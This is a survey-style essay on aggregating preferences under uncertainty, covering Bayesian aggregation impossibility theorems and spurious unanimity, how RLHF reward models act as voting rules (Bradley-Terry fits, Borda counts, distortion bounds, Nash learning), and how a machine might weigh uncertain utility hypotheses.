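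q(s₁)U(f(s₁)) + … + q(sₖ)U(f(sₖ)).

(His proof needs infinitely many states, but the formula is easier to read with finitely many.) The zero and unit of U are still arbitrary, but, as Mongin and Pivato explain, the person's preferences determine the probabilities completely. Economists therefore treat q as the person's beliefs, and two people's beliefs can differ.

### A venture that both people like

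Suppose Ann and Bob can enter a venture that leads to outcome x if an event E occurs and to outcome y otherwise. Declining is worth 0 to both.

| | Ann | Bob | Group, using averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Utility of x | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Utility of y | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Expected utility of the venture | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

Ann and Bob each expect the outcome they want, which is x for Ann and y for Bob. Both would enter the venture, so weak Pareto requires the group to enter it too. But a group that averages their beliefs and utilities expects to lose 0.5 and declines.

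Whether or not E occurs, one person gains 1 and the other loses 2, so x and y are each worth −0.5 to the group. The group would therefore decline the bet whatever the averaged probability of E.

### Two impossibility theorems

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that combine beliefs and values separately and then maximise expected utility. They assumed that

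- the group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities,
- the group's utilities depend only on its members' utilities,
- the group adopts any beliefs that all its members share, and
- the group's decisions always satisfy Pareto.

They proved that such a group must take its probabilities from a single member.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, obtained a similar result from a single profile, without requiring the group to combine beliefs and values separately. He assumed that the members and the group all satisfy Savage's axioms. If two people have different probabilities, and their utilities are neither the same nor exactly opposed however the zero and unit are chosen, then weak Pareto forces the group to adopt one person's probabilities and utilities, and no group preference that satisfies Savage's axioms can meet strong Pareto.

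His proof starts from a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and shows that this sum can't be an expected utility for the group. Here is the proof for Ann and Bob.

1. By Pareto, the group's value for an act is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, plus a constant. Call the weights v and w.
2. We can split this sum by state. If E occurs, an outcome contributes 0.9v times Ann's utility plus 0.1w times Bob's. If E doesn't occur, it contributes 0.1v times Ann's plus 0.9w times Bob's.
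3. The group also has its own probability p for E and its own utility function G. Apart from constants, the two contributions must therefore equal pG and (1 − p)G, so the first is p/(1 − p) times the second.
4. Ann's utility counts nine times as much in the first contribution as in the second. So if v isn't zero, p/(1 − p) = 9 and the group shares Ann's probability of 0.9. In the same way, if w isn't zero, the group shares Bob's probability of 0.1. One of the weights must therefore be zero.

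Strong Pareto requires both weights to be positive, which is impossible. Weak Pareto allows one to be zero, but then the group's preferences are the same as the other person's.

For two people, Hylland and Zeckhauser's conclusion follows from this. Suppose the group copies Ann in the venture. Since the group's utilities can't depend on anyone's beliefs, it must keep Ann's utilities when the beliefs change. Whenever she and Bob disagree about probabilities, one of them must be a dictator, and it has to be Ann. So the group always adopts her probabilities, and since the group's probabilities can't depend on anyone's utilities, it must also adopt hers when the utilities are different.

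Larger groups have some room for compromise if one member's utilities depend on the others'. Suppose Cleo's utility always equals Ann's plus Bob's, and Ann, Bob and Cleo give E probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. If the group weights their expected utilities by 1, 2 and 1, an outcome contributes Ann's utility plus 1.5 times Bob's to the weighted sum, whether or not E occurs. The group therefore gives E a probability of 0.5 and satisfies strong Pareto. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that a group must have a probability dictator if nobody's utilities are a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant.

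Comparing people's utilities doesn't remove this impossibility. Even if everyone agrees that a unit of utility matters as much for Ann as for Bob, the fourth step forces one weight to zero. Giving up IIA doesn't help either, because Mongin considers only one profile. So a group that escapes Arrow's theorem through Keeney's judgments about people or through relative utilitarianism still faces this second problem when its members disagree about probabilities.

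### Whether the agreement should bind the group

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1997, Mongin (2015) calls agreements like Ann and Bob's spurious because people agree on what to do while disagreeing on the reasons. In his view, a preference alone does not give the group a reason to act. He argues that the group's reasons must come from its members' reasons, and if these conflict, the group has no reason to follow the shared preference or to do the opposite.

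In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a few conveniences. He thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

Such agreements are easy to construct. Suppose Ann thinks an event more likely than not, Bob thinks it less likely than not, and they rank two outcomes in opposite ways. Both then prefer the act that gives Ann's favourite if the event occurs and Bob's favourite otherwise to the act with those outcomes swapped. Mongin shows that under Savage's axioms, a suitable event exists whenever two people's probabilities differ.

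One reply is that people should be free to do what they all want. Billot and Vergopoulos (2014) find it puzzling that weakening Pareto lets a society contradict its members' unanimous view. But Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a unanimous decision can be legitimate whatever its reasons. If Ann and Bob both sign up for the venture, others may have good reason not to stop them. That doesn't mean an adviser who cares equally about both, and knows their total utility will fall by 1 whatever happens, should recommend it.

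Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse raise a more difficult objection. By Mongin and Pivato's account, the three argue that an outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. For example, x might be a firm winning a contract, which is worth 1 to Ann only because of what she expects the contract to bring. A group that averages its members' utilities for x is then also averaging the beliefs hidden in those utilities. Hild and colleagues describe a group that keeps switching between two options as it describes the outcomes in more detail. This casts doubt on any rule that treats beliefs and values separately, but it doesn't give the group a better reason to accept the venture.

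### Requiring shared probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, propose a weaker Pareto condition. Their example is a duel in which each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying. Both will fight if each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. Gilboa and his colleagues argue only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

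They call an act a lottery if everyone agrees on the probability of each of its possible results. Their restricted Pareto condition requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. It does not apply to the duel or to Ann and Bob's venture, because the people involved disagree about the probabilities.

If the group and its members satisfy Savage's axioms, with a technical strengthening, this condition holds exactly when

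- the group's probability for every event is a weighted sum of its members' probabilities, with weights that add up to 1, and
- the group's utility for every outcome is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant.

The two sets of weights can differ, and further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights. The averages in the venture's table follow one such rule.

Harsanyi's theorem explains the utilities. Events whose probability everyone agrees on can take the place of a roulette wheel, so the theorem applies to acts that depend only on those events.

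For the probabilities, suppose everyone thinks an event has an even chance of occurring. Every member is then indifferent between getting x if it occurs and y if it doesn't, and getting the reverse. The group must be indifferent too, so unless it finds x and y equally good, it must also give the event a probability of one half. Because each person can divide any event into parts as small as they like, a geometric argument extends this result from even chances to all probabilities. The group's probability must then be a weighted sum of the members'.

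The main difficulty with this solution is private information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, Ann and Bob start with the same probabilities for three states, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann then learns that the third state is false, and Bob learns that the first is. Both now give the second state a probability of 0.04, but Ann gives the first 0.96 and Bob gives the third 0.96.

They must choose between an act that pays 100 in the first and third states and an act that pays 100 in the second. Each thinks the first act has a 96 per cent chance of paying. They agree on every relevant probability, so a strict version of the restricted condition requires the group to choose the first act. Averaging their probabilities also favours it. But together they know that the second state is the true one, so the first act pays nothing.

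*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), published in *Theoretical Economics*, makes a further criticism. To identify the acts that count as lotteries, a planner has to know people's beliefs, and those beliefs already reveal which states each person has ruled out. The planner could therefore pool the information instead of averaging the probabilities. This criticism is convincing when people disagree because they have seen different things, but less helpful when they judge the same evidence differently.

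We may also not need agreement on every relevant probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a unanimous preference if everyone would still have it under a single shared set of probabilities, even one that nobody holds. They reason that tastes can't be wrong, but when two people's beliefs are incompatible, at least one person may be mistaken.

If E has probability p, the venture is worth 3p − 2 to Ann and 1 − 3p to Bob. Ann would accept it only if p were above two-thirds, and Bob only if p were below one-third, so no single probability would lead both to accept. If Bob instead had Ann's utilities and gave E a probability of 0.8, they would still disagree about E, but any probability above two-thirds would justify their choice. This test seems closer to what makes the original agreement suspicious, which is that Ann and Bob agree only because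 their beliefs differ.

### Keeping full Pareto

Those who want to respect every unanimous preference have to change what they require of the group, and weakening the expected utility axioms isn't enough by itself. According to Mongin and Pivato, the impossibility remains even if the group only has to satisfy statewise dominance, which requires it to prefer one act to another if it prefers the first act's outcome in every state. A group that values both x and y at −0.5 violates this condition if it accepts the venture.

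The group could instead rank options by the sum of its members' expected utilities. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that this satisfies every Pareto condition if an outcome's value to the group is allowed to depend on the state. With equal weights, x contributes 0.7 and y contributes −1.7 if E occurs, while x contributes −1.7 and y contributes 0.7 if it doesn't. The group therefore ranks x above y if E occurs and below y otherwise, although neither Ann nor Bob thinks E affects how good x is.

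Such a group also has no definite belief about E. Its choices would be the same if we gave E a probability of 0.5 and doubled each contribution, or gave E a probability of 0.25 and multiplied the contributions by 4 when E occurs and by 4/3 when it doesn't. Mongin doubts that this resolves the paradox in a meaningful way, since it also removes the probabilities that made the theory interesting.

Another approach gives each person, and the group, a set of probabilities. Someone with such a set prefers one act to another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set, so they may be unable to rank many acts. Eric Danan and colleagues worked out in 2016 what Pareto implies for such groups, as Nakamura (2025) recounts in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* The group's utility is again a weighted sum of its members' utilities,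 and its set of probabilities must lie within the set of every member who has a positive weight. If the members' sets have no probability in common, the group has to give at least one member zero weight.

The reason is that some bets matter to only one person. A lottery with a one-third chance of x and a two-thirds chance of y is worth 0 to Bob, the same as declining, but −1 to Ann. When acts lead only to that lottery or to declining, the group has to follow Ann's preferences. If it gave her a positive weight but also considered a probability that she ruled out, it would sometimes fail to share her preference.

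This approach works only when the venture's problem doesn't arise. Suppose Ann gives E a probability between 0.7 and 0.95, and Bob gives it one between 0.05 and 0.3. Both still accept the venture, but their sets don't overlap, so the group must ignore one of them. If we widen the sets until they share a probability, Ann's and Bob's expected utilities under that probability add up to −1, so at least one is negative and they can't both accept. More generally, if everyone's sets share a probability, any preference they all have holds under that probability, so every agreement passes the no-betting test. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) also attributes the limits of Danan and colleagues' result to spurious unanimity.

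Nakamura shows that the problem remains even if people can treat some probabilities as more plausible than others. In his model, each person gives every probability a penalty, which is zero for the most plausible and higher for the less plausible. One act is at least as good as another if, under every probability, its expected utility plus the penalty is at least as high as the other's expected utility. These preferences can violate transitivity and independence. He also assumes that for each person, some pair of outcomes matters only to that person.

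Under full Pareto, the group's penalty for any probability must be at least as large as each member's penalty multiplied by that member's weight. The group must give some probability a penalty of zero, so every member with a positive weight must also consider that probability one of the most plausible. If Ann's single most plausible probability for E is 0.50 and Bob's is 0.51, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each finds the other's figure almost as plausible. People's best estimates rarely match exactly, so a group that satisfies full Pareto will usually have to ignore someone. However, Nakamura's proof relies on outcomes with arbitrarily high and low utilities, and a group that never faces large stakes might avoid the problem.

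Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a different unanimity condition, which also covers people who haven't expressed an opinion. In most cases, this condition makes one person a dictator over tastes. They blame spurious unanimity here too, which they find can arise even when everyone has the same set of probabilities. They weaken the condition so that it no longer applies to such agreements. The resulting rules give the group its own set of probabilities. For each combination of the members' probabilities, that set contains at least one probability that respects it.

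## Reward models trained on many people's choices

Developers of AI language models combine many people's preferences when they train a model on human feedback. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

1. People see a prompt and two outputs that a language model has written in response, and they choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model to these choices. A reward model gives each output a single number, its reward.
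3. The developer trains the language model further so that its outputs earn higher rewards on average. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from its original behaviour.

The second step usually relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs x and y have rewards r(x) and r(y), the chance that someone chooses x over y is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

If the two options have equal rewards, x has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73 per cent if x's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make people's actual choices most probable.

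The third step uses these rewards as vNM utilities for the group. For any given prompt, a language model produces each possible output with some probability, so it is a lottery over outputs. Apart from the penalty, the training objective is to maximize the lottery's expected reward.

### Where aggregation enters

The formula has one reward function and no term for who made each choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula therefore treats annotators, the people who make the choices, as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. If the annotators' judgements do differ, fitting the rewards amounts to applying an aggregation rule.

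Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three outputs in the order a, b, c, and 40 per cent rank them b, c, a. Everyone always chooses the output they prefer, and the developer samples all pairs equally often. The table gives the share of choices that each output wins and the best-fitting rewards when c's reward is fixed at 0.

| Output | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
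|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| b | 0.4 | – | 1 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| c | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The reward model gives b the highest reward, although 60 per cent of people prefer a to b. Its rewards imply, by the formula, that people choose b over a in 58 per cent of comparisons. No three rewards can reproduce all the win rates, because a usually beats b and b always beats c, yet a beats c only 60 per cent of the time. The best fit gets the comparison between a and b wrong because doing so brings it closer to the other two win rates. Without c, the fit would be exact, and a's reward would exceed b's by 0.41.

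The rewards also imply that the group is indifferent between getting a for certain and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of b and a 20 per cent chance of c. Nobody compared any gambles, so this indifference comes entirely from the formula.

The method violates only one of Arrow's conditions, IIA. If the 40 per cent changed their order to b, a, c, everyone would still rank a and b the same way relative to each other. But a's average win rate would rise to 0.8, while b's would stay at 0.7, so a would come first. The other conditions hold as long as each output can have any reward. The method accepts any set of rankings, produces a complete and transitive order, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

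Further training can magnify a small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies each output's original probability by e^(s × reward), where s is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then scales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the three outputs start out equally likely, b's final probability is 51 per cent when s is 1 and 95 per cent when s is 10.

### Why the rewards follow win rates

The fitted rewards rank the outputs by their average win rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this for data from people who disagree in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work.

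1. At the best fit, no small change in an output's reward can improve the fit. With the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens when the average win rate that the rewards predict for the output equals its actual one. For a, the predictions are 42 per cent against b and 78 per cent against c, which average to 60 per cent.
2. We can include a comparison of each output with itself, counted as an even chance. Every output then faces the same list of opponents, so its predicted average depends only on its own reward, and a higher reward always gives a higher average.
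3. An output with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher reward.

When everyone ranks all the outputs and the developer samples pairs equally, an output's average win rate is its Borda count on a different scale. For example, output a gets two points from 60 per cent of people and none from the rest, an average of 1.2 out of a possible 2. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this amounts to replacing each person's utility for an output with the share of outputs they rank below it, counting the output itself as half, and averaging across people.

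If the developer samples some outputs more often than others, comparisons with those outputs count for more. Suppose the developer draws the two outputs in each pair independently, and a and b are equally common. Then b comes first if c makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and a comes first if c makes up less. The group's choice between a and b can therefore depend on how often a language model wrote c, which nobody ranks first.

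Here c could be a slightly worse paraphrase of b, since everyone ranks it just below b. Halpern and colleagues think this problem is especially likely with language models, which often write the same answer in many different ways. They describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and co-authors, which gives outputs less weight when they have close neighbours. It doesn't help in this case, because b still leads a by 0.575 to 0.55 if a has a weight of one half and b and c have a quarter each. The method's guarantee assumes that nearly identical outputs have nearly identical win rates, but here everyone prefers b to c.

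The conflict can also be between criteria rather than people. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied a public dataset in which annotators made half the choices by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safety training. A model trained on the harmlessness choices gave the harmful response the higher reward in 4 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent for a model trained on all the choices.

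Their remedy is to fit a range of possible rewards to each output, so that the spread shows disagreement, and to judge each output by the low end of its range. This reduced the figure to 13 per cent in their best version. Accuracy in predicting which ordinary responses people found more helpful fell only from 68 to 66 per cent.

### Noise as a unit of utility

The Bradley-Terry formula can also describe a single person whose choices vary. Suppose Ann chooses x over y 73 per cent of the time and Bob 95 per cent. If the formula applies equally to both, the gap between x and y is 1 for Ann and 2.9 for Bob, so Bob seems to care almost three times as much.

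But Bob may be a more careful reader. A more general version of the formula multiplies each person's utility gap by a number β, which measures how closely choices follow utilities. We can infer only the product of β and the gap from Bob's choices. A gap of 2.9 with β at 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with β at 2.9. Assuming that everyone has the same β removes this ambiguity by putting Ann's and Bob's utilities in the same unit. This apparently technical assumption about noise is therefore an interpersonal comparison.

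The assumption matters most when choices are very noisy. The chance of choosing x over y is then roughly one half plus β/4 times the utility gap, so averaging people's choices is almost the same as averaging their utility gaps. Ranking outputs by win rate is therefore close to ranking them by total utility in the shared unit. When people almost always choose what they prefer, each choice counts the same however strong the preference, and ranking by win rate gives the Borda count.

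Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one situation in which the fitted order matches the order of average utilities even if people always choose what they prefer. In that situation, people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every output, and independently across outputs. They also describe a case where the two orders differ. A chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Information about grants therefore loses most comparisons, although it helps poor students far more than it bothers the others.

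In general, choices alone don't reveal which output has the highest average utility. The following two sets of utilities both fit the example with a, b and c.

| | Utilities of the 60% for a, b, c | Utilities of the 40% for a, b, c | Averages for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.46, 0.36 |
| Second set | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.94, 0.04 |

Option a is best on average in the first case and option b in the second. People would make the same choices in both cases, so RLHF picks b each time.

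### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this lack of information can reduce average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the same β. A policy is a language model's set of probabilities for its outputs. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility that any policy could achieve to the average utility that the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable average utility, even with unlimited data.

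If each person makes only one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. When β is 5, someone choosing between utilities of 1 and 0 picks the better output more than 99 per cent of the time, and the limit is about 2.5.

For example, suppose β is 5 and there are many outputs. About 20 per cent of people assign a utility of 1 to one special output and 0 to the rest. The other 80 per cent assign 0 to the special output and 0.1 to each of the others. The minority almost always chooses the special output. The majority's preference is weak, so it chooses the other output only about 62 per cent of the time. These effects cancel, so every output wins half its comparisons. No method can identify the special output from these comparisons, even though its average utility is about 0.20 and the others average 0.08.

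Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward model. Nash learning treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce outputs that people prefer to the other's.

| Method | Distortion without a penalty for moving away from the original model | Distortion when the policy must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
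| RLHF | At least about β, and at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit |
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

Nash learning therefore achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof uses the constants L = 1/4 and ℓ, which is about 0.1 when β = 5.

1. Suppose someone's utilities for two outputs are u and v. The chance that they choose the first is at most ½ + β(Lu − ℓv). The curve in the Bradley-Terry formula never rises above this limit when utilities lie between 0 and 1.
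2. Averaging over people gives a limit on one policy's win rate against another that depends only on the average utilities of the two policies.
3. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. So L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the highest average, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ.

The corresponding proof for RLHF without a penalty uses the first inequality twice, so its upper bound is the square of the Nash bound.

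The exponential result comes from another failure of IIA. Almost all the comparisons in this example involve an output c, which the original model hardly ever writes. The penalty prevents training from making c much more common, so in practice training can only shift the policy between a and b. Most people slightly prefer a, and about 73 per cent of choices between the two favour it. But a very small minority strongly prefers b to both a and c, so b beats c slightly more often than a does. Since the data consist mostly of comparisons with c, b gets a higher reward than a.

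This example depends on a large difference between the outputs people compared and those the original model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. They also point out that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' choices, uses the same formula, so its top model could be far from the best on average.

Distortion measures worst cases, so Nash learning can still do worse than RLHF in a particular case. In the example with a, b and c, Nash learning picks a, which is much better than b under the first set of utilities but much worse under the second. Average utility also depends on a common scale. Here that scale comes from the shared β and the limits of 0 and 1 on utilities, so the bounds don't show how to avoid interpersonal comparisons.

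### Training a model towards a maximal lottery

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning without a penalty leads to a maximal lottery, a randomised choice that no other lottery beats by majority margin. This still holds when some people like two outputs equally, provided they choose between them at random.

The paper also tests the idea on Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters. The model has to name a favourite colour from red, blue and green. For each experiment, a program generated 2,048 choices by repeatedly drawing two colours and a member of an imaginary population to choose between them. One copy of the model was then trained with ordinary RLHF, and another with a form of Nash learning.

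In the main experiment, 60 per cent of the population ranks the colours blue, red, green and 40 per cent ranks them red, green, blue. This is the example above with blue as a, red as b and green as c. The results follow the theory closely.

| Population | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue, red, green; 40% red, green, blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
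| A third each with the orders in Condorcet's cycle | Always the same colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The experiments show that real training can reproduce these effects, but not how often the effects matter in practice. They use one prompt, three one-word answers and simulated people who never make mistakes. They also don't test adding an option that creates a cycle, which can change the probabilities a maximal lottery gives the existing options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that some of the work linking alignment to maximal lotteries and Nash learning is still in preprint and is not settled practice.

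### When the reward model can't give each output its own number

The Borda result assumes that the developer can set every output's reward separately. Real reward models have to score outputs that no annotator has seen, so they calculate rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a reward model adds up features with fixed weights, fitting it with the Bradley-Terry formula can violate even weak Pareto. The fitted rewards can rank one output above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

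This can happen because the same few weights determine every reward. Changing the weights to respect one unanimous preference also changes the predictions for many other pairs and may make the overall fit worse. The result covers many other measures of fit, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with a similar one won't help. Using only the majority's choice on each pair won't help either, because Ge and colleagues prove that every such rule for these reward models also violates Pareto.

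There is a rule that respects unanimity and also follows the majority on every pair whenever some set of weights can do so. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a method developers could use, which violated each condition less often than the Bradley-Terry fit did. The impossibility proofs show that violations can occur, so a real reward model may break two of Arrow's conditions instead of one. They don't show that violations are common.

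### Does RLHF inherit Arrow's theorem?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argued that Arrow's theorem applies to reward models trained on many people's choices, because developers have to combine annotators' rankings of a model's outputs into one ranking. He concluded that no single voting rule lets developers align a model democratically, treating all annotators equally. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes, more narrowly, that every way of fitting a reward model to several annotators gives up one of Arrow's conditions, and that developers usually don't say which.

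Arrow's theorem applies to a rule that turns people's rankings into a single order of rewards, at least when annotators can rank outputs in any order. Calling the result a reward doesn't change this. But the theorem doesn't rule out treating people equally. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit counts every annotator's choices in the same way and has no dictator, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

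Mishra also uses a different theorem of Sen's, about individual rights. According to this theorem, a group can't always respect unanimous preferences while also letting at least two people each decide a private matter. In his example, a model can call a political party fascist, say it isn't fascist, or say the question is complicated. The first annotator ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. The second ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last.

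This example doesn't produce a conflict. Choosing "not fascist" respects the second annotator's right to decide between that and "complicated", and it violates no other right or unanimous preference. A conflict would arise if both annotators preferred "fascist" to "not fascist". The first annotator's rights would then exclude "fascist", the second's would exclude "complicated", and the Pareto principle would exclude "not fascist".

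Mishra proposes aligning each model narrowly with a particular group of users. In the extreme case, each user has a separate model, and Arrow's theorem no longer applies because there are no differing preferences to combine. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much this can help. If half of the users assign utilities of 1 and 0 to two outputs and the other half assign 0 and 1, any policy that treats all users the same gives an average utility of one half, while a policy that chooses outputs according to each user's type can give everyone 1.

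They propose a version of Nash learning for groups that may overlap, such as users of a certain age and users in a certain country. It needs only one choice from each person, and its distortion for every group at once approaches the limit Gölz and colleagues found for the whole population. They tested it with people's ratings of four coffees, which they used to simulate the choices and to measure utility. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

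But the method still has to combine preferences within each group. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the limit is no better than before. A separate model for each person would need far more data about that person than developers usually have. Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that personalised models may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. When an output affects people other than the user, a personal model leaves out their preferences.

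A second reply is that developers could collect richer data than rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), a position paper by Vincent Conitzer and co-authors, points out that since Arrow, social choice theorists have also studied utilities, approvals and grades. Even a second choice from each annotator can help. With one choice each, a population that is indifferent between two outputs looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two choices per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population.

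Richer data don't supply a common scale. If annotators rated outputs from 0 to 10, a model fitted to the ratings would recover the average rating, but an 8 from Ann might not mean the same as an 8 from Bob. Asking annotators to compare gambles between outputs wouldn't establish a common unit either. To keep IIA without a dictator, a developer still has to compare people somehow, for example by assuming that they all use the rating scale in the same way.

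Developers could also give up IIA knowingly, which seems reasonable in the example with a, b and c. The comparisons with c show that 40 per cent of people put a last while nobody puts b last, and a group might well prefer b as a compromise. But this doesn't justify letting c's influence depend on how often a language model happened to write it, so a developer who knowingly accepts the Borda count should also choose the comparison outputs deliberately.

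Annotators can also exploit the rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the 60 per cent who prefer a pretended to prefer c to b, b's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4. a's would stay at 0.6, so a would come first.

*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) treats the formula for fitting the rewards as a choice of voting rule and proposes formulas that approximate other rules. Some developers already use a different voting rule without describing it as one. Halpern and colleagues note that many training projects first replace the annotators' choices on each pair with the majority's choice. The rewards then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by how many others they beat by majority, and *a* comes first instead of *b*.

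## When a machine is unsure which utility function is right

A machine that serves only one person doesn't have to combine different people's preferences, but it faces much the same problem if it isn't sure what that person wants. Suppose a machine orders dinner for someone and has two hypotheses about their vNM utility. It gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that they care only about avoiding meat, and 0.4 to the hypothesis that they care only about taste. It has to choose between a vegetable curry and a better-tasting steak. The machine could average each dish's utility under the two hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities.

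| | Probability | Utility of curry | Utility of steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian hypothesis | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Taste hypothesis | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The machine orders the curry. But suppose we double the utilities in the taste hypothesis, so that the steak gets 2 and the curry still gets 0. The hypothesis still describes the same preferences, but the steak's average is now 0.8, and the machine orders the steak.

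A hypothesis's probability and unit affect the choice only through their product. A machine with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and units of 1 and 2 makes the same choices as a machine with probabilities of 3/7 and 4/7 and equal units. Evidence about the person's preferences can change the probabilities but not the units, because changing a unit doesn't change what a hypothesis predicts.

The machine could ask the person. A reliable answer would raise one hypothesis's probability to 1, and the units would no longer matter. But the units also affect whether asking is worth the interruption. Suppose an interruption lowers utility by 0.75 under the vegetarian hypothesis and by nothing under the taste hypothesis, so the expected loss is 0.45. With the original units, knowing the answer raises the expected utility of dinner from 0.6 to 1. That gain of 0.4 is smaller than the loss, so the machine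 shouldn't ask. With the taste unit doubled, knowing the answer raises expected utility from 0.8 to 1.4, and the gain of 0.6 justifies the interruption.

### Why average at all

The average has the form of Harsanyi's weighted sum, with hypotheses in place of people. His assumptions are easier to accept here than for a group. If the curry is better under every hypothesis and one of the hypotheses is right, the curry is better for the person. Ann and Bob's agreement on a venture was suspect because they had different beliefs about the facts, but the machine uses the same beliefs under every hypothesis. Diamond's objection about the coin toss doesn't apply either, because a hypothesis isn't a person who deserves a fair chance.

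*A fungibility theorem*, a post on LessWrong, supports a weighted sum without assuming that the machine has vNM preferences. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better by one measure of value without doing worse by another. If the machine can choose between policies at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the values, with no negative weights.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. One commenter adds that the weights may have to change with the available options, as they do under some bargaining rules, so a machine could make only Pareto optimal choices without maximising any one weighted sum. Another replies that a single set of weights is enough if we judge a policy by its expected results over all the choices the machine might face. The reply seems right, but it requires a probability for each of those choices, and different probabilities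 may lead to different weights.

The weights matter less when one option is a good compromise. Suppose the menu also has a bean stew with a little bacon, which scores 0.7 under both hypotheses in the original units. If the vegetarian unit stays at 1, the stew has the highest average for any taste unit between about 0.64 and 3.5.

### Outcomes with an agreed value

One way to fix the units is to find something that seems to matter equally under both hypotheses, such as a dessert the person would like. Suppose that getting the curry instead of the steak is worth twice as much as the dessert under the vegetarian hypothesis, and that getting the steak instead of the curry is worth four times as much as the dessert under the taste hypothesis. If we give the dessert a value of 1 under both, the gaps between the main courses are 2 and 4. The weighted gaps are then 1.2 in favour of the curry and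 1.6 in favour of the steak, so the machine orders the steak.

Suppose the person would also like faster delivery, but the fractions are reversed, with a quarter under the vegetarian hypothesis and a half under the taste hypothesis. If we give faster delivery a value of 1 instead, the curry wins by 2.4 to 0.8. The person's preferences under each hypothesis don't show which anchor is right.

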